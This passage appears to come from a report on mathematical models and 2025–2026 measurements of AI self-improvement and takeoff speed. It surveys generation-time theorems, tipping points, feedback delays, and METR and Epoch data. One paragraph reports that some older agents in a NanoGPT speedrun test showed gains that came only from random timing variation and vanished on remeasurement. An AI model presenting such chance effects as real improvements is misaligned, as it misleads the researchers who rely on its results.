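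This limits what estimates of returns can show, because the test adds up times over every level of ability and researchers can measure only the levels AI has already passed. Returns above 1 today are evidence that progress is accelerating, but they don't show that it would continue to infinity. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the system's ability would stay finite at every date, but a forecaster using power laws would conclude that it was heading for a finite-time singularity.

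Among smooth equations, the range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow. Moravec found that a small change in the rule moves the curve out of this range. Ord's main result is that the range becomes much wider when improvement comes in steps.

### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. The smooth equations leave out this delay, so in them every gain helps with further research immediately. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*.

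If each cycle of AI improving AI takes a year and adds A² to ability A, then ability starting at 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and more than 10 trillion over five years. It remains finite after any number of cycles. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², from the same starting point, reaches infinity in six months.

Ord proves that a process of this kind has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

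- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Ability eventually passes every finite level if the cycles continue forever.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If ability never passes some level, it cannot reach infinity however many cycles there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and ability has no upper limit, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and together they raise ability past every level.

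Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability reaches a number with 620 digits after four cycles, or about two years. It never reaches infinity, though, because the cycle times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, add up without limit. In the second example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains, though tiny, add up without limit. Ability rises by little more than 500 points in the first hundred years, then goes to infinity within the next seven months.

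Anyone living through these two processes would call the finite one more abrupt. The theorem shows whether a formula diverges, which is only loosely related to how fast change would be at any given time.

Only the generation time, the length of each cycle, shows whether the process could diverge. Most forecasts use the doubling time, which also depends on how much each cycle achieves. A one-second cycle that doubles ability has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. If each cycle achieves more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every cycle still takes a year. Solomonoff's loop could diverge because each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

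### Four phases

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that gives a model tools and instructions. But this software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

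If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum time, and each one multiplies ability by the same factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles reach that minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

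A minimum cycle time prevents ability from becoming infinite but doesn't make the transition gradual. Suppose every cycle doubles ability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, ability would reach infinity after ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the cycles stop getting shorter after about nine years. At ten years, ability is about 9 billion times its starting level and growing 4,096-fold a year.

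Davidson and Houlden's central case has a similar shape, although it uses different equations. The pace jumps, stays nearly constant for a while and then declines. The jump replaces Ord's faster-than-exponential phase because their main simulation starts after that phase.

Their central case also depends on how fast developers can train new models. Doublings every 11 days are hard to reconcile with training runs that last months, unless many improvements work on models that already exist or several doublings arrive in one batch. In one version of the model, training time has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up some efficiency gains. This changes the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But this version lets training time shrink as far as necessary, and Ord objects that it probably can't. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise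 finds that, when research is very productive, the length of the development cycle limits how fast it can accelerate.

### What a minimum cycle time does to Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom's explosive example reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover only because each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if each cycle brought one doubling and had a minimum length.

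| Shortest possible cycle | Thousandfold gain after the crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| One month | 22 months |
| Three months | 3 years |
| One year | 10 years |

If each cycle takes at least a year, the explosion becomes steady exponential growth, but a one-month minimum hardly matters here. Bostrom's moderate takeoff is therefore easily compatible with Ord's argument.

Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, is harder to reconcile with the time training takes. He assumed that software changes alone would be enough for doublings within seconds. If a better system takes even a week to train, a takeoff within days leaves time for at most one training cycle. It would then need either an improvement that works without retraining and keeps working, or an enormous gain from a single cycle. The theorem doesn't rule out such a gain, and Bostrom's scenario of one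 missing insight would produce one. The case for the fastest takeoffs therefore now depends more on single jumps than on the feedback loop.

The result mostly favors Kurzweil. In Ord's models with a fixed generation time, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite, and adding A² in each cycle produces a double exponential. Kurzweil's double exponential had seemed to require a very specific rule, dA/dt = kA log A, but these models produce one without any logarithm.

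Ord's phases fit Kurzweil's curve less well. A double exponential keeps accelerating, whereas Ord expects the growth rate to level off once research runs at machine speed. On the logarithmic chart Kurzweil uses for computing per dollar, Ord's curve would bend upwards for a time and then become a steep straight line. But a minimum generation time would not affect Kurzweil's formula for a long time, because the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to a month until about 2218. If cycles of a few months are possible, his forecast for 2045 would not change.

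### One record, three curves

All these models represent ability as a number, and the choice of measure can change the shape of the curve, as with the Elo chess ratings mentioned earlier. Ignoring draws, a player with a 400-point Elo lead is ten times as likely to win as to lose. The table follows an imaginary program that gains 50 points every year and plays an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
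|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | even | 50% |
| 24 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo lead rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the chance of winning follows a logistic curve. A reader who looked only at the last column would see an abrupt change in the middle and a plateau at the end, although the program improved at a constant rate on the Elo scale.

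A finite-time singularity can also result from the choice of measure, as in the earlier case of a system that stops making mistakes. Suppose the system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 hours of work, and developers cut that number by two each year. The error rate falls in a straight line to zero in five years. Meanwhile, the average time between errors rises from 100 hours to 125, 167, 250 and 500, and then to infinity. After t years it equals 500/(5 − t) hours, the same kind of hyperbola that people once fitted to world population. Ord compares this infinity with one in the first equations for the edge of a black hole, which physicists took decades to establish was a result of the coordinates they were using.

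The same problem affects the models of AI research, because in most of them A measures efficiency. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what they describe, since the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but the researchers need not be any cleverer. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might leave a system poor at tasks whose answers are hard to check, and much recent progress has come from training on tasks with easily checked answers.

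The predicted shape also depends on whose clock is used. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter pointed out that minds running on ever faster computers might not notice a speed explosion, because their own thinking would speed up with everything around them. In Solomonoff's loop, every doubling takes two years by the clocks of the AIs doing the research, however little time passes outside. They experience steady exponential growth and could work forever without reaching the date when speed becomes infinite.

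A minimum generation time would seem longer to AI researchers that think faster than people. For a researcher thinking 30 times as fast as a person, a month-long training run would feel like two and a half years. At 120 times human speed, it would feel like ten years. As the researchers sped up, they might therefore find progress slower and slower, even while people saw it as rapid.

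## Tipping points, delays and ceilings, 2025–2026

In the growth models described so far, AI improves steadily and the dispute is about how its pace changes. A system can also stay almost still while pressure on it builds, then move quickly to a new state. A *tipping point* is the level of pressure at which the old state disappears. A ball in the left-hand valley of a W-shaped track behaves this way if somebody slowly lifts the left end. The ball barely moves until the valley flattens out, then rolls to the other valley, even though the lifting hasn't sped up.

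### A slow push and a sudden climb

Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, applies this picture to AI with an equation from earlier work on climate:

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

X stands for AI capability and F for the outside push from growing computing power, data and investment. The other terms are easier to read once the brackets are multiplied out:

dX/dt = F − aX + a(p + q)X² − apqX³

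The term −aX represents the difficulties that hold AI back. The squared term represents feedback, in which more capable AI speeds up its own improvement. The cubed term represents limits such as shortages of energy or hardware, which matter most when X is large.

With p = 2/3, q = 1/3 and no push, X can rest at 0, 1.5 or 3. The states at 0 and 3 are stable, meaning X returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 1.5 is a threshold. X sinks to 0 if it starts just below 1.5 and rises to 3 if it starts just above. The table shows how these states move as the push grows.

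| Push, F | Lower stable state | Threshold | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.10a | 0.11 | 1.30 | 3.09 |
| 0.20a | 0.27 | 1.06 | 3.17 |
| 0.25a | 0.39 | 0.91 | 3.21 |
| 0.28a | 0.51 | 0.76 | 3.23 |
| 0.289a | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.23 |
| 0.30a | none | none | 3.24 |

When F reaches about 0.289a, the lower state and the threshold meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a *fold*. Raising F to that point moves X by only 0.63, but the slightest further increase sends X to about 3.2. Removing the push afterwards doesn't bring X back down, because the state at 3 is stable without it.

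X climbs slowly at first. With a = 1 and the push held 0.02 above the fold, X takes 10.5 units of time to get from 0.63 to 1. It then takes only 5 to get from 1 to 2.5, and slows again as it nears the upper state. People could therefore pass the tipping point well before they noticed anything unusual. Nobody has measured a for AI, so a unit of time could be a month or a decade.

In this model the change is continuous, as Kurzweil expects, but X ends up far above its earlier trend. The lower stable state exists only because −aX pulls X down, so X would sink back to zero if the push stopped before the fold. This makes the equation, like the chaotic rule for insect numbers, a better fit for investment, or for the share of research that labs hand over to AI, than for AI capability. Shen presents the model as an analogy and says that X is not calibrated to any measure of AI.

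With only one changing quantity, the model can't be chaotic either. Shen notes that chaos becomes possible once a model includes more interacting parts, such as many AI agents, human institutions and the infrastructure they share. Even without chaos, a random shock could start the climb unexpectedly, before the push reached the fold. At F = 0.25a, the shock would have to lift X from 0.39 to above 0.91.

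### The same beginning, with and without a ceiling

Setting q to zero removes the cubed term and so also removes the upper stable state. Once X passes the fold, it then reaches infinity in finite time.

Shen compares this runaway (q = 0) with a version that has a very distant ceiling, at about 1,000 (q = 0.001). Both use a = 1, p = 0.95 and a push held 0.02 above the fold. The table shows how X changes in each.

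| Time since the fold | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 11 | 3.18 | 3.15 |
| 11.3 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| 11.39 | 183 | 72 |
| 12 | infinite since 11.396 | 1,000 |

At time 11, more than 96% of the way to the point where the unbounded curve becomes infinite, the two values differ by only 1%. Anyone whose measurements had a larger error than that could only guess which curve they were on. Growth on the bounded curve is still abrupt, since X rises another 300-fold after time 11, nearly all of it in less than half a unit of time. The bounded curve illustrates Ord's point that a hyperbola may turn out to be the beginning of a larger S-curve.

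A low ceiling is easier to detect, because the curve bends sooner. But real data on AI have been ambiguous too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take human experts, then measures the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the data for the same 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, in June 2025.

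Ge and colleagues also multiplied two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. The resulting forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. They conclude that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

Their S-curve fits the task lengths more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but they acknowledge the comparison is unfair. METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths, which gives early models as much weight as recent ones, whereas the squared error depends mostly on the few models with the longest tasks. The plateau is also an assumption of the two-curve model, which has no third S-curve for a future breakthrough. Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about the same assumption. Models released since July 2026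 provide a better test than comparing fits to the older data.

### Feedback that arrives late

Shen's equation has no delay. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes one, much like Ord's generation time, between a gain in capability and its effect on further research. Whether gains then build on each other depends on three quantities:

- *a*, how much one more unit of capability could raise research productivity (a different quantity from Shen's a)
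- *χ*, the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and training and benefits later research
- *σ*, how much harder the same unit makes further progress

Their combination, R = χa/σ, plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if R is below 1, its effect fades.

Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 6%, the lab achieves half of that gain, and progress becomes 4% harder. R is then 3/4, or 0.75. If the lab gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, so that it achieves 90% of the gain, R rises to 1.35 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though the AI is no better at research than before.

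R doesn't depend on the size of the research budget. More staff and computers make progress faster, but they speed up the feedback and the hardening equally. A rich lab can therefore advance very quickly with R at 0.5, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

Slow growth doesn't rule out an R above 1 either, because of the delay. However much a lab spends, an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each delay. If the delay is half a year and R is 1.05, the gain takes at least seven years to double, which is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. If R is 2, it can double every six months. To go faster, the lab has to raise R or shorten the delay.

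The runaway also ends by itself. Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder near it. Eventually σ outgrows the feedback and R falls below 1. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another runaway. In his simulations, human-level AI lies halfway to the limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. The delay is half a year.

| Feedback, a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
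|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The rows range from a takeoff slower than Kurzweil's to one of about five months, and Burtsev says there is no direct estimate of *a* with which to choose between them. He took the 24 years in the top row from surveys of experts and chose most of the other settings for illustration.

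The table also suggests that crossing the threshold need not matter much in itself. Feedback far below the threshold shortens the second stage by 19 years. If a were slightly under 3, R would stay just below 1 throughout and the dates would be almost the same as in the third row, because R is above 1 only briefly in that row.

Burtsev's scenarios with several competing developers distinguish the effect of research effort from that of feedback. In a global race with 20% more research effort than his standard case, the first human-level AI arrives after 9.0 years and superintelligence 4.4 years later. An open network with 20% less effort takes 9.8 years to reach human level but only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence, because its members learn more from one another and have a shorter delay. The open network is therefore closer to a runaway, even though it reaches human level later.

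### When infinity is certain and when it is impossible

Shen and Burtsev each assume a particular equation. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that hold for many equations at once. Let I be capability, I₀ its starting level and c a positive constant. If I always grows at least as fast as cI^p, with p greater than 1, it reaches infinity no later than

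T = 1 / [c(p − 1) × I₀^(p−1)].

With I₀ = 10, c = 0.01 and p = 2, T is ten years, as it is for the hyperbola in the first table of growth curves. Progress can be irregular, as long as it never falls below the minimum speed. If p is at most 1 and I never grows faster than cI^p, it stays finite at every date.

The framework then adds physical limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a fixed power supply limits how many bits a data centre can process each second. Memory and network connections also impose limits. Jafari and colleagues take the tightest of these limits and multiply it by a factor for how much a system at level I gains from each bit it processes.

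A cap on power keeps the formula from reaching infinity if this factor grows no faster than in proportion to I. If the factor grows as I², the formula still reaches infinity even with a constant power supply. So the common argument that AI will run out of electricity rules out a runaway only if there is also a limit on how much more a smarter system can get out of the same computing.

Money has a similar role. When lenders limit borrowing and chip prices rise with demand, the capital available for AI grows exponentially at most, so investment alone can't produce a finite-time singularity, though it can still add to p. Suppose better software adds 0.8 to p, the extra computing funded as AI becomes more capable adds 0.2, and extra data adds 0.1. The total is 1.1, enough for a runaway. If a chip shortage removed the contribution from computing, p would fall to 0.9, which is too low.

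These results depend on what the variable I measures. Jafari and colleagues define it by how far a system's errors on a fixed set of tests have fallen towards the lowest possible level, on a logarithmic scale. This measure cannot become infinite, which is a problem for the framework. A system that starts with twice the minimum error, for example, can gain only 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) before it reaches the minimum.

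The value of p also depends on the scale, as the shape of the curve did for chess ratings. If capability grows with p = 2, its square grows with p = 1.5. Jafari and colleagues wrongly say that rescaling the test results leaves p unchanged.

They propose estimating p by comparing the speed of improvement at different levels of capability, and they give a formula for how much data this takes. If the measured speeds vary as much as capability does, on logarithmic scales, detecting a p of 1.2 with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm would take about 155 independent measurements, compared with the 15 models Ge and colleagues had. Detecting a p of 1.1 would take about 620 measurements.

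### How far AI research may be from the threshold

Nobody has fitted the models of Shen, Burtsev or Jafari and colleagues to data on AI. The models show that certain shapes are possible and which quantities matter, but they give little indication of which shape is likely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues come closest to estimating a threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power.

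Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Existing estimates imply that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The researchers also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of efficiency has needed a doubling of effort. For AI alone to supply that effort, each 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, which is a rise of about 15% per point.

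They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule one out in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and a first draft.

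The 15% threshold is also very sensitive to its inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI research would already have crossed. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is above 15%.

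Even a loop above the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two steps, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Improving that step can never reduce the total computing power needed by more than half. A spurt can also end because a method is already close to its maximum efficiency. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get only twice as efficient.

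The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much better at other valuable work. AI research would then speed up while the economy grew at its usual pace, and Christiano's test would not detect the speedup because it uses world output. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a possibility. According to the METR note, the evidence for such limits is too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

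### What labs would have to measure

To estimate the threshold, researchers would need to know how much a more capable model increases research output. A lab could measure this with a randomised trial that gives some teams a stronger model than others. Surveys of engineers are cheaper but unreliable, since engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Researchers would also need a breakdown of research spending and figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms have improved. Labs publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for their own research.

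Testing for Shen's kind of tipping point would require different data. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the example with p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, a disturbance takes almost seven times as long to fade at F = 0.28a as it does without a push. Researchers could look for this slowdown in a quantity that returns to its usual level after a disturbance, such as AI's share of research work after an outage, if that level were steady enough to show a recovery.

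Labs could estimate the delay from their own records. For each improvement that came from AI, they would need to know when it was found, when the first model trained with it was ready, and when researchers began using that model. The proportion of these improvements that reach a new model would help estimate χ.

The ceiling is the hardest to estimate, because a distant ceiling has almost no effect on early progress. Labs could still look for ceilings on individual parts of the process by recording how close each part is to its known limit and how much effort each further gain takes. If the easy parts were nearing their limits while AI made little progress on the rest, researchers could anticipate the end of a spurt before growth in overall capability slowed.

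## What measurements of AI progress say about the shape, 2025–2026

Ge and colleagues' two-curve forecast has the length of tasks that AI can complete levelling off from about July 2026. METR published new measurements four months after that date, and they showed no sign of a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. At the new rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. The curve has clearly steepened, but Kurzweil and Bostrom disagree about whether it will keep steepening.

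### One bend or many

The table lists estimates of how fast the *time horizon* of the best models has been doubling. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Some estimates use overlapping data, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
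| Greenblatt, during 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's January 2026 update, recent models only | about 3.5 months | about 10 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The two middle estimates come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives the figure of about 3.5 months and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The pace hasn't slowed yet, but the doubling time hasn't shortened since January either. In Solomonoff's loop each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas these figures look more like one exponential followed by a faster one.

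Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 2024. The best score on its Capabilities Index rose 90% faster from April of that year, and METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October. Around then, developers were introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared four measures and found that three had accelerated around that time. The fourth used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on these problems into task lengths, which doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026.

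The bend also looks different when each company's progress is plotted separately. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still being updated in late 2026, points out that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled only once. Many people credit the later speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nobody explained the earlier one that way, because agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The data are sparse, and both causes could have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up.

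METR investigated from inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment raised the possibility that AI was doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the one capability graph that METR could publish. A jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration is harder to exclude with so few points.

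### How good is the yardstick?

The time horizons are much less certain than their trend. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

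ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026). A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

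The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through this easier range would seem to speed up even if models were improving at a constant rate. But GPT-5 already had a horizon of more than two hours in August 2025, so this can't explain the fast growth since then.

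### The curve that bends most

The sharpest published bend is in a more basic measurement, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code.

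*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in training computation removes a fixed percentage of the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of it. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the next by 0.08 and the one after by 0.064. Steady growth in computing would therefore flatten the curve, and only much faster growth in computing or much better algorithms could steepen it.

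gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once, and it had plenty of unused computing power for even larger training runs. This would be an overhang in Bostrom's sense, which can speed up progress only once. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the future than the sevenfold figure.

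Some details of the data support gw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 had scored about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, so OpenAI could apparently have achieved part of the later gain sooner by training larger models. Mowshowitz also mentions that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into pieces, which affects the score. He reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, but he doubts this and takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

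Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer stressed the same limitation when he published the company's loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss was almost flat in the years up to 2025, so it would have badly understated progress in that period.

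The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that this could hide the gain from better pretraining. Until someone tests this, it remains unclear how loss, the measure with the steepest bend on record, relates to ability.

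### From research tasks to research speed

Bostrom's case depends on AI doing more of the work of improving AI, and its measured success at that work is rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

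Doubling the number of tasks an agent completes does not necessarily double the amount of research done. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. Such tasks fill half of the researcher's time, and the other half does not change.

| Tasks the agent completes | Researcher's time per task | Speed-up on these tasks | Speed-up of all the researcher's work |
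|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times | 1.03 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times | 1.17 times |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times | 1.46 times |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 times | 1.7 times |

With these numbers, the improvement from March to October makes the researcher only about 13% faster. The table also shows why a steady rise in reliability could have a sudden effect. Going from 80% to 100% more than doubles the speed of the agents' tasks, while going from 23% to 46% raises it by about a third. But those tasks are only half the job, so the researcher's overall speed will always less than double, however good the agents become.

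Measures of activity can be even more misleading. In September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by METR's Thomas Kwa that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

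A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a productivity gain of about 15% per point on Epoch's index, so this result meets it only if the two models are no more than about four points apart. The trial was also a pilot with one task whose result is easy to measure, and research as a whole probably speeds up less.

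Experiments also require money and computing power, which faster thinking does not replace. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 of human labour. The best agents made real progress but were better value than people only for budgets of up to about $3,000. Two older models had merely exploited random variation in the timings, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because METR's setup gave the agents constant access to expensive hardware, which they used wastefully.

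An AI that chose its experiments better would ease this bottleneck, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured that skill in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they went from about a quarter of the experts' level to above it in less than a year. This is the best evidence so far that AI can relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments as well as the shortage of researchers.

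Eight tasks are a small sample, however, and models are weaker at other kinds of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Success at either task is hard to check automatically.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI looks much less impressive in ordinary work inside AI companies. He compares horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete with 80% success. Extending METR's measurements gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the gaps narrow to 33 and 41 times. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon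 grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Some of that gap comes from the comparison. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a problem, and staff who know the codebase would finish sooner. Its tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much real work. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks given to agents inside companies may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. These points weaken his figures for absolute ability more than his finding about slow growth, although five months is a short time to measure a trend.

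### An economy that has barely noticed

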